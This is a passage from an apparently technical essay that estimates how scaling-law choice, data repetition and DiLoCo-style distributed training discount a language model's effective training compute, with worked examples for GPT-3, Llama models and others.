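Rahman's overtraining ratios suggest a reason. He lists the 160-billion-parameter run as overtrained by a factor of 7.0. At 176 tokens per parameter, that implies an optimum of about 25. Several other entries imply the same optimum at quite different budgets, so he seems to compare every run with a reference model at one fixed ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues get an optimum of 25.6 when they leave five outlying runs in their data. With the reference model held at that ratio, the refit gives 0.321 for the larger run, the same as Rahman's figure. A reference run that isn't quite optimal needs slightly more compute, which makes every χ slightly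 too high.

### The shape of the penalty

How much χ falls depends only on how far the run's ratio of tokens to parameters is from the optimum for its budget. Suppose the ratio is r times the optimal one. At a fixed budget, the model is then smaller than optimal by a factor of √r, and the number of tokens is larger by the same factor. Substituting this into R makes A, B and C cancel:

$$\chi(r) = \left(\frac{\beta\, r^{\alpha/2} + \alpha\, r^{-\beta/2}}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

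For an undertrained run, r is less than 1. Under the refit, the penalties are:

| Distance from the optimal ratio | Change in model size | Rise in R, overtrained | χ, overtrained | χ, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 0.8% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 8% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 30 times | 5.5 times | 19% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 35% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

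A developer who misses the best ratio by a factor of two wastes about 4% of the compute, less than the usual error in counting it. At a factor of 10 the waste is 37%, and at a factor of 100 it is 82%. The two directions cost almost the same because α and β are almost equal in this fit. For ratios up to about 10 times too high or too low, a simpler expression is accurate enough for most purposes:

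$$\chi \approx e^{-(\alpha+\beta)(\ln r)^2/8} \approx e^{-0.089\,(\ln r)^2}$$

The approximation gives 0.62 at r = 10, where the exact value is 0.63. At r = 100 it gives 0.15 instead of 0.18, so heavily overtrained models need the full formula.

*Abra* (2026) reports that training image-generating diffusion models at twice the optimal ratio raises their loss by less than 0.5%. By contrast, it finds a substantial penalty even for modest overtraining in Gemstones, an open family of language models with 48 million to 2 billion parameters. That penalty is hard to reconcile with the refit, which predicts that total loss rises by only about 0.2% at twice the optimal ratio for a language model with a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP. The refit is based on a different family of models, and loss may rise faster in Gemstones as the ratio moves away from the optimum. If so, the 0.96 in the first row is too high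 for models of that kind.

There is less doubt that the penalty grows as models move further from compute-optimal training. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) compares overtrained audio models with a frontier extrapolated from seven compute-optimal points. All the overtrained models had a higher loss than the frontier predicts for their compute. The gap was larger for the smaller, more heavily overtrained models, including one with 135 million parameters trained on 940 times its optimal number of tokens.

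#### Holding the loss fixed instead

The same penalty can be expressed as extra compute. A run with a χ of 0.63 has used 1/0.63, or about 1.6 times, the compute an optimal run would need. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) credits De Vries (2023) with calculating this overhead for models trained past the optimum. The personal blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the refitted constants. According to its table, a model with half the optimal number of parameters needs 2.5 times the tokens and 26% more compute to reach the same loss. A model with a fifth of the optimal number needs 77 times the tokens and 15 times the compute.

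The overhead rises so steeply because below a certain size, a model can't reach the target loss with any amount of text. More text can shrink the data penalty towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the size penalty. Under the refit, this minimum is about 15% of the optimal size. Similarly, a model of any size needs at least about 14% of the optimal number of tokens to reach the target loss.

This limits the quality-adjusted compute of a model of a given size. With 8 billion parameters, R cannot fall below the size penalty of 0.173. An optimal run would reach that level with 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model's adjusted compute stays below that figure however long a developer trains it. Llama 3 8B is at 1.31 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would double its raw compute to 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP but raise its adjusted compute by only about a fifth, to 1.59 × 10²³ FLOP.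 In general, the limit is 6(KN^α/A)^(1/γ), which grows with nearly the square of the model's size.

### Mistakes that spoil the calculation

The optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute budgets grow, because β is slightly larger than α in the refit. Using 20 at every scale is therefore only an approximation. The optimum is 24.6 at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 18.4 at Gopher's published budget of 5.76 × 10²³, and 16.1 at 10²⁶. Schaeffer and colleagues find that it drops by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, depending on how they count the parameters of the original models.

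For a run near the optimum, this hardly matters. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at exactly 20 tokens per parameter still has a χ above 0.99. The error grows further from the optimum, where the loss curve is steeper. Dividing Llama 3 8B's 1,875 tokens per parameter by 20 gives a ratio of 94 instead of 103, and a χ of 0.19 instead of 0.18. The difference is larger for Rahman's 160-billion-parameter model. Putting Rahman's overtraining ratio of 7.0 into the formula for χ(r) gives 0.72, which is too high because the refit's own optimum at that budget is 16.7 tokens per parameter, making the correct ratio 10.6. Calculating R and inverting it avoids the problem because it doesn't require an optimal tokens-per-parameter ratio.

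Comparing total loss instead of reducible loss, R, makes the discount too small. GPT-3's predicted total loss is 2.009, and an optimal run with the same compute would reach 1.992, a difference of 0.8%. Most of both numbers is E, which no amount of compute can remove. The gap in reducible loss is 9%, and raising the ratio of reducible losses to the power 5.61 gives the χ of 0.61. Applying the same power to the ratio of total losses would give 0.96, making GPT-3's balance of model size and training length look almost optimal.

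Chudnovsky and colleagues also warn that judging the damage from repetition by loss alone understates its practical effect. In their experiments, increases in loss of 2% to 4% corresponded to 19% to 33% of the compute.

Mixing a measured loss with the refit's E is just as risky. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, which is small beside a loss of 2 but about 16% of GPT-3's reducible loss. If an analyst subtracted E from a measured loss, an error of that size would change C_opt by a factor of more than two. E also depends on the text and the tokeniser, so the refit's value doesn't apply to another developer's loss figures.

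Llama 3 8B has about 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, but it used only 5.5 times the necessary compute (1/χ), so the two ratios are not interchangeable.

The ratios are easy to mix up. The blog Educating Silicon notes that Llama 3 70B has about 200 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the optimum, but then looks up ten in a column of *total* tokens and concludes that the model needed about three times the optimal compute. In the same table, the row where tokens *per parameter* are ten times the optimum has 0.4 times the parameters, four times the tokens and 1.59 times the compute. For Llama 3 70B, the formula gives about 1.7.

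*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) contains a similar error. It describes Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. The model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and the paper takes 20 as the recommended ratio, so the correct multiple is about 14. Llama 2 7B has a χ of 0.54, whereas a model trained at 290 times the recommended ratio would have a χ below 0.1.

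The third decimal place of the exponents matters because the formula raises numbers in the billions and trillions to these powers. Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding DeepMind's β from 0.2849 to the published 0.28 biased the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. In the refit, rounding the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 while keeping A and B unchanged raises GPT-3's χ from 0.61 to 0.64.

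## How the choice of scaling law changes the discount

Llama 3 8B has an allocation factor of 0.50 under the constants Hoffmann and colleagues printed in 2022, and 0.18 under the constants Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. N, D and raw compute are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the scaling law.

### The same models under the 2022 constants

Both laws use the same formula with different constants. The 2022 paper prints A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 for the size penalty, and B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 for the data penalty. With these, the power 1/γ that converts reducible loss into compute is 6.51, compared with 5.61 in the refit. For GPT-3:

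1. The size penalty is 406.4 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.061.
2. The data penalty is 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251.
3. The reducible loss R is their sum, 0.312.
4. An optimal run reaches this R with 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, so χ = 1.06 / 3.15 = 0.34.

The refit gives 0.61. The table repeats the comparison for other models, including the run from Rahman's results with 160 billion parameters and 28.2 trillion tokens. The last column uses more precise exponents (0.3392 and 0.2849), which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source files.

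| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best ratio, refit | Best ratio, 2022 constants | χ, refit | χ, 2022 constants | χ, 2022 constants unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 19 | 87 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 18 | 91 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 18 | 93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 19 | 77 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 18 | 95 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
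| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 17 | 139 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Rahman's 160B run | 176 | 17 | 134 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The 160-billion-parameter run is overtrained by a factor of about 10 under the refit but almost optimal under the 2022 constants. Its size penalty is nearly the same under both laws (0.061 and 0.063), but its data penalty is 0.025 under the refit and 0.070 under the 2022 constants. The two penalties are therefore close to balance under the 2022 constants, while under the refit the data penalty is so small that more parameters would have helped more than more text.

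The choice of scaling law can reverse the ranking of two models. Under the refit, GPT-3 has more quality-adjusted compute than Llama 3 8B (1.9 × 10²³ FLOP against 1.3 × 10²³), but under the 2022 constants Llama 3 8B has over three times as much as GPT-3.

### The dispute over the 2022 constants

The 2022 constants imply that Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to be compute-optimal, had less than a quarter of the tokens per parameter it needed. The same paper's other two methods gave no such result. For a model with 175 billion parameters, they put the optimal training length at 3.7 and 4.3 trillion tokens, and the fitted formula put it at 12.0 trillion. (The paper lists the compute for that last run as 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but 6ND gives ten times as much, so this is probably a misprint.)

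Besiroglu and colleagues examined this inconsistency. They recovered the losses from a plot whose colour scale has only 256 steps, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

The log likelihood (higher means a better fit) was 562 for the printed constants, 838 for the unrounded constants and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore caused most of the poor fit, but the difference between the unrounded constants and the refit is still far too large to be chance.

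The original confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power *a*, with *a* between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500.

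The fitting software averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the result very small, so the software stopped early and the fitted constants were inaccurate. It also stopped early on each of the resampled datasets used to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the intervals came out too narrow.

This makes the refit the better default, though it uses a partial dataset and leaves out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, which the formula fitted badly. Older results need some care because many used the 2022 constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list several, including a widely read blog post on running out of training data and some of Epoch AI's own work.

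The refit's optimum also holds under Schaeffer and colleagues' corrected model sizes, but that check doesn't cover other text or training methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats scaling-law estimation as a case of the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. It cites several reassessments, including one by Czech and colleagues (2026) on systematic biases in fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. That method is one of the two that agree with the refit.

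### Why Kaplan's law gave a different optimum

In the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 (0.88 before an adjustment for batch size). At GPT-3's compute budget, the adjusted law gives an optimal size of about 520 billion parameters. Under that law, GPT-3 is overtrained by a factor of nearly nine, whereas under the refit it is undertrained by a factor of 11.

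In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues explained the gap by reproducing Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then correcting one feature of the procedure at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a web corpus.

| Procedure | Exponent *a* | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
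| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Count the output layer's operations | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the output layer, so they undercounted compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Their warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run. Small models needed extra tokens to get past it, so the best model size at low compute budgets looked too small and seemed to grow too fast with compute. They also used the same large batches for every model, which left the small ones only a few hundred training steps.

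Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference from Kaplan's exponent, but Porian and colleagues found that it had little effect on the exponent. All three causes matter less in larger models. χ should not be computed from Kaplan's law, because that law's optimum reflects badly tuned small models and an incomplete FLOP count.

### Other data and other architectures

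A law without such errors can still be wrong for a particular model, because its constants depend on the text and the training setup. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. They also fitted it to Muennighoff and colleagues' training runs on C4, an older web corpus. The next table applies the different constants to the same three models.

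| Law | Best ratio at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Best ratio at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | χ, GPT-3 | χ, Llama 3 8B | χ, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of Chinchilla runs | 24 | 17 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 2022 constants | 32 | 139 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| C4 | 83 | 29 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| FineWeb | 9 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 9 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The FineWeb laws explain more than 99% of the variation in the single-pass runs used to fit them, but they are useless for large models. Llama 3.1 405B took about four million times as much compute as the largest of those runs, and at that scale the optimum under the FineWeb law is less than one token per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues designed their experiments to study data repetition, not to find the optimum for frontier models. They used one learning rate and one batch size for every model, which may have biased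 the exponents much as it did for Kaplan.

Constants may not carry over between two setups even when both use the same corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues took their constants from DeepMind's C4 runs, but these explained only 71% of the variation in their own 29 single-pass runs on C4. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those 29 runs, the figure rose to 99%. The refit also changed the recommendation for training on a limited supply of text, from smaller models and more passes to larger models and fewer passes.

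The evidence on how data quality changes the optimum is mixed. DeepSeek found that better data favours larger models, with an exponent *a* of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same corpus and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. DeepMind got 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code.

For Llama 3, Meta fitted a scaling law to its own data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens (about 41 tokens per parameter) for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under this law, Llama 3.1 405B is almost exactly compute-optimal. It is overtrained by a factor of 2.3 under the refit and undertrained by a factor of 3.6 under the 2022 constants. Because loss changes slowly near the optimum, the three fits still give similar values of χ (1.00, 0.94 and 0.88).

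Meta's law predicts only the best N and D, not the loss of other combinations, so calculating χ for a run far from the optimum requires a penalty curve from another law. The best ratio of tokens to parameters in Meta's law rises about 1.5-fold with each thousandfold increase in compute, reaching about 32 at Llama 3 8B's budget. Combining that ratio with the refit's penalty curve gives Llama 3 8B a χ of about 0.26.

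Mixture-of-experts models probably need more tokens per *active* parameter than dense models, by a roughly estimated factor of three when one parameter in eight is active and six when one in 32 is. For a model with 40 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the refit's dense optimum gives a χ of 0.55. If the best ratio is three times as high, χ is 0.81. A scaling law fitted to dense models can therefore make a well-proportioned mixture-of-experts model look badly overtrained.

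### Repeated text

The Chinchilla formula counts a repeated token the same as a new one. In practice, a tenth pass over a text improves the model less than the first, because by then the model has learned most of the text's general patterns. Later passes increasingly teach it details of that particular text, which don't help it predict other text.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) replaced D with a smaller number of *effective* tokens. If a developer has U unique tokens and makes q additional passes after the first, the effective number is:

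$$\hat{D} = U\left[1 + q^{*}\left(1 - e^{-q/q^{*}}\right)\right]$$

The constant q\* determines how quickly repeated text loses value. Lovelace and colleagues estimate it at 7.75 on FineWeb, which makes a tenth pass worth 33% of the same amount of fresh text. On the C4 runs, q\* is 23.8 and a tenth pass is worth 70%.

In this formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping, but they can't raise the loss. But when Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2026), its loss fell over the first several passes and then rose. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such cases, but left most of them out of their fit.

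Lovelace and colleagues instead keep the full token count in the data penalty and add a separate penalty for repetition:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left[U(1+q)\right]^{\beta}} + P\,q^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\varphi}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

On FineWeb, P = 3.271 × 10⁻⁷, δ = 1.675, φ = 0.6355 and κ = 1.345. The penalty grows faster than the number of passes and is greater for larger models and smaller datasets. This form explains 99% of the variation among multi-pass runs, compared with 58% for effective tokens.

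Take a model with 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens, which is 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the FineWeb constants:

1. The size penalty is 0.656 and the data penalty, for 1.6 billion tokens, is 0.578. Their sum is 1.234, which gives a χ of 0.965 if we ignore repetition.
2. With q = 7, the repetition penalty is 0.135, which raises the reducible loss to 1.369.
3. The ratio of the two reducible losses is 0.901. Raised to the power 1/γ, which is 5.67 for this law, it becomes 0.555.
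4. The corrected χ is 0.965 × 0.555 = 0.54.

Repetition thus wastes almost half the compute of a run whose proportions look nearly ideal, assuming the reference run has as much fresh text as it needs. The value of χ ranges from 0.51 to 0.57 within the uncertainty that Lovelace and colleagues report for the repetition penalty (±0.014), but the choice of formula changes it more. Effective tokens give 0.63, and a simpler version of the new penalty, PqN/U with P = 0.02305, gives 0.41.

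The training recipe also changes the penalty. *Weight decay* pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. Kim and colleagues found that their most oversized models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual amount reduced P in the simpler formula by about 70%, but raised the loss of runs that made only one pass over the data.

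None of these experiments comes close to frontier scale. Lovelace and colleagues tested models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes over the data. For a hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model that makes ten passes over 1.5 trillion tokens, their four-constant penalty is almost ten times the simpler one. The four-constant penalty would lower χ by 21%, and the simpler one would lower it by 3%. The formulas also assume that the whole dataset is repeated equally often, so they don't cover runs that repeat only some documents.

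### How errors grow outside the fitted range

Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at nine compute budgets, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 13,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. They saw signs that a simple power law may not hold that far. The relationship between compute and optimal model size curved slightly, and fits to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their data gave different predictions. They concluded that their laws might overestimate the optimal size of large models.

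The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also has wide statistical uncertainty at this scale. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, it is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A run of that size with 39 tokens per parameter could have a χ of 0.64 or 1.00, depending on which end of that range is right.

*Skaling* (2026) compares how well different formulas predict runs outside the range of the fit. On one collection of runs, the Chinchilla form's error far outside the range was about three times its error inside. On an L-shaped selection of those runs, its error far outside was about four times its error inside and more than six times the error of the paper's own formula. The Chinchilla form adds separate penalties for size and data, while the paper's formula does not simply add them. If the paper's formula is closer to the truth, the closed-form expression for χ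 no longer applies, and an analyst would have to search numerically for the run that reaches the same loss with the least compute.

Small errors in counting parameters can change a fitted exponent considerably. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the parameter count of every model in the Chinchilla data by up to about 40 million in either direction, as counting embeddings differently might do. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Multiplying every model's size by the same factor left α almost unchanged, because it shifts all models equally on a logarithmic scale.

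Converting loss back into FLOP magnifies such errors. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute (2^5.61) under the refit and 91 times as much (2^6.51) under the 2022 constants. The further apart two runs are in loss, the more their estimated compute ratio depends on the exponents.

Some of the error in a scaling law cancels when the law predicts the loss of both the actual run and the optimal one. Rounding the 2022 exponents raises GPT-3's predicted reducible loss by 10%, from 0.283 to 0.312. It also raises the predicted loss of the optimal run, so χ falls by only 19%, from 0.42 to 0.34. If the same 10% error occurred in a measured reducible loss, nothing would offset it, and the estimate of the optimal compute would be 47% too low.

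Testing one constant at a time is a misleading way to estimate the uncertainty. The refit's standard error for B is 62% of its value, but B and β vary together because a higher B with a higher β can fit the same runs almost as well. It is better to resample the original runs, refit all the constants to each sample, and calculate χ each time. This still captures only the sampling error of one dataset, which is often smaller than the difference between datasets.

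### Reporting the result

Anyone reporting χ should name the scaling law and give its constants to at least four significant figures. They should also give a second value from a law fitted to different runs, preferably ones that resemble the model in question, and the range between the two. The 2022 constants are a poor choice for the second value, since they differ from the refit largely because of a known mistake, but they are useful for checking older publications. If the model is a mixture of experts or was trained on much of its text more than once, the report should state whether χ accounts for that.

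For dense models, the C4 law is a reasonable second choice, though it too comes from much smaller runs. Across the refit and the C4 law, χ ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for Llama 3.1 405B, 0.42 to 0.61 for GPT-3 and 0.18 to 0.29 for Llama 3 8B. This gives GPT-3 an adjusted compute of 1.3–1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama 3 8B 1.3–2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 has the higher figure under the refit and Llama 3 8B has it under the C4 law, so an analyst should not rank one above the other on this measure.

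## Estimating the discount for limited communication

The communication factor η has to be estimated from experiments, unlike the allocation factor χ, which follows from a formula. Researchers train the same model twice on the same number of tokens, once with a full exchange at every step and once with replicas that rarely merge. They then convert the difference in loss into compute.

### Waiting time and lost learning

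Slow links can lengthen a run, reduce how much the model learns, or both. Waiting for updates lowers utilisation but doesn't change the finished model, so η should include only the lost learning. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that waiting comes to dominate large runs and gets worse with newer generations of chips. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the distributed run that produced Covenant-72B spent 94.5% of its time computing. The other 5.5% made the run longer but doesn't lower its η.

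### How DiLoCo merges replicas

Most of the evidence on η comes from DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Between merges, an *inner optimiser*, usually AdamW, trains each replica. At each merge, an *outer optimiser* uses the replicas' average change to update the shared model. The outer optimiser usually has momentum, meaning it also adds a fraction of the changes from earlier rounds. This keeps the model moving in directions that recur across rounds. Without momentum and with a step size of 1, the new shared model is the average of the replicas.

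The replicas drift apart between merges partly because they train on different text and in smaller batches. If eight replicas divide a batch of fixed size, each sees an eighth of the tokens at every step, so its estimate of the best direction is noisier. After the first step their parameters also differ, which pushes their next steps further apart. Rahman pictures two replicas descending parallel valleys, where the average of their positions may be on the hill between them.

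Some of the loss occurs even without drift. AdamW scales the change to each parameter by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are, and averaging the scaled changes doesn't give the same result as scaling the average. An optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient is an extreme case. If three replicas compute gradients of +1, +1 and −5 for a parameter, a data-parallel run would average them to −1 and use a negative sign. Separate replicas would take the signs first, and those average to +1/3, so the parameter would move in the opposite direction.

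Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, measured this effect by merging replicas of a 178-million-parameter model after every step. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss was 3.157, compared with 2.880 for data-parallel training. Merging every 30 steps gave a loss of 3.208. Most of the gap was therefore present even when the replicas had no time to drift apart, although the two experiments used different outer optimisers, so the split between the causes is approximate.

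### Rahman's four factors

Rahman models η as a product:

$$\eta = \eta_H \times \eta_{\text{comp}} \times \eta_{\text{rep}} \times \eta_{\text{act}}$$

| Factor | What causes the loss | Rahman's values |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Replicas train for H steps between merges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Machines compress the updates they exchange | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | The merge averages replicas that learned from different text | 0.15 to 0.90 |
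| η_act | Sites that each hold part of one model compress the intermediate results they pass on | 1 if each replica is kept whole; about 0.56 for eight parts on cautious assumptions |

The merge interval has its own formula:

$$\eta_H = 1 - \alpha \log_{10}(H)$$

This α is separate from the exponent in the scaling law, and it shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, Rahman sets it at about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps gives 1 − 0.05 × 1.70, or about 0.91. If η_comp is 0.99, η_rep is 0.70 and no replica is divided, η is 0.63. The replica term causes most of the discount here and in most of the runs that Rahman models.

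The formula for η_H has two weaknesses. First, it gives no penalty at H = 1, because merging at every step is taken to be ordinary data-parallel training. That is true if the machines average gradients *before* the optimiser acts on them, but DiLoCo averages afterwards, and the 64-replica experiment shows how much worse this can make training. Second, the formula gives the same penalty for any number of replicas, even though a single replica has no others to drift away from.

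A well-calibrated η_rep could correct for both errors. But η_H and η_rep would then mean little separately, and it is safer to estimate their product from a measured loss. Multiplying that estimate by η_H again would count the interval penalty twice, because the loss of a model trained with H = 30 already includes it.

### From a loss gap to a share of compute

The most useful measurements come from Charles and colleagues, who trained data-parallel models and DiLoCo models with one, two, four and eight replicas. They tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method, on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four replicas. The main experiments used 20 tokens per parameter and H = 30.

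Their fitted curve for data-parallel training is L = 18.129 × N^−0.0953. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so loss falls with compute to the power 0.0953/2. Inverting this gives:

$$\eta = \left(\frac{L_{\text{data-parallel}}}{L_{\text{replicas}}}\right)^{2/0.0953} \approx \left(\frac{L_{\text{data-parallel}}}{L_{\text{replicas}}}\right)^{21}$$

For 550 million parameters and eight replicas, the ratio is 2.653/2.698 = 0.9833. Raising it to the power 21 gives 0.70, the same as the earlier estimate by interpolation. The next table gives the formula's results for all the published losses.

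| Parameters | η, 1 replica | η, 2 replicas | η, 4 replicas | η, 8 replicas | Compute needed with 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.23 times |
| 90 million | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.90 times |
| 180 million | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.62 times |
| 335 million | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.53 times |
| 550 million | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.42 times |
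| 1.3 billion | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.32 times |
| 2.4 billion | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.25 times |
| 4 billion | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.95 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.94 | – | – |

The last column is 1/η. Using the slope between neighbouring model sizes instead of the fitted curve changes it little, to 2.13 for the smallest model and 1.26 for the one with 2.4 billion parameters. The smallest model's row is the least certain, because the paper lists its training length as 70 million tokens, probably a misprint for the 700 million that the 20-to-1 rule gives.

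Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty for four or eight replicas shrinks steadily as models grow. The separate curves that Charles and colleagues fitted for each number of replicas extend this trend, and they imply that four replicas should do better than data-parallel training above roughly 4 billion parameters. That didn't happen. With four replicas, the loss was 0.006 higher than with data-parallel training at both 4 and 10 billion parameters, and η stayed at about 0.95. (The paper gives the gap at 4 billion as 0.18%, but the losses it prints differ by 0.27%.)

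One possible reason is that the two largest models ran with predicted settings instead of tuned ones. The choice of prediction rule affects η substantially. At 10 billion parameters, one-replica DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.086 under one rule and 2.103 under another, which correspond to η values of 1.04 and 0.88.

The loss curve also becomes less reliable at this size. It predicts a loss of 2.02 for the 10-billion-parameter data-parallel model, but the measured loss was 2.090. This 3.5% error is small for a loss forecast but equivalent to a factor of two in compute. Most of it cancels in η, because both losses in the ratio are measured, but the error in the curve's slope remains. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, the measured loss scaled as model size to the power −0.068, compared with −0.0953 in the curve. With the measured slope, η for four replicas at 10 billion parameters is 0.92 instead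 of 0.94.

Charles and colleagues also tested whether the results hold for overtrained models, using up to four replicas and 4 and 16 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They kept the settings they had tuned for shorter training. On logarithmic axes, the curves of loss against compute were nearly parallel at all three training lengths, and switching between DiLoCo and data-parallel training changed the loss much less than changing the model's size or training length. An η measured at 20 tokens per parameter is therefore a reasonable estimate for a moderately overtrained run. There is no similar check for eight replicas, where the penalty is larger.

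### The interval between merges

Charles and colleagues tried merging intervals (H) from 1 to 300 steps. Merging at every step gave the highest loss, which fits the explanation that DiLoCo averages its updates too late. Loss rose with H across the other intervals, but less in larger models.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) gives exact losses for a 178-million-parameter model trained with eight replicas. Its two data-parallel runs, at 178 and 512 million parameters, provide a loss curve for the conversion.

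| Steps between merges | Loss | Compute lost relative to H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | – |
| 60 | 2.957 | 5% |
| 120 | 2.976 | 19% |
| 240 | 3.008 | 37% |

Under Rahman's formula, each doubling of H subtracts the same amount from η_H. In this experiment, the first doubling subtracts 5 percentage points, the second about 13 and the third about 18. A logarithm fitted to short intervals would therefore underestimate the penalty for long ones, at least for a small model. Rahman's α is much smaller for large models, and if the penalty shrinks that much, the shape of the curve matters less.

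The timing of the merges also affects the result. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the interval between merges during training. It reached a lower validation loss than ordinary DiLoCo (2.784 against 2.802) with fewer merges (73 against 100). Data-parallel training reached 2.723. The average value of H is therefore not enough to predict η for a method that varies H.

### More than eight replicas

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) interprets the results of Charles and colleagues as a 1.5-fold loss of compute when going from one node to eight. It "naively" estimates that 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a centralised run, assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes 4.43 such increases, and 1.5^4.43 is 6.0.

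The starting figure of 1.5 matches the 335-million-parameter model in the table above. If we start from the 2.4-billion-parameter model instead, the same method gives 2.7 times the compute at 10,000 nodes, and if we start from the smallest model, it gives 35 times. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and a large model is more relevant to a large run.

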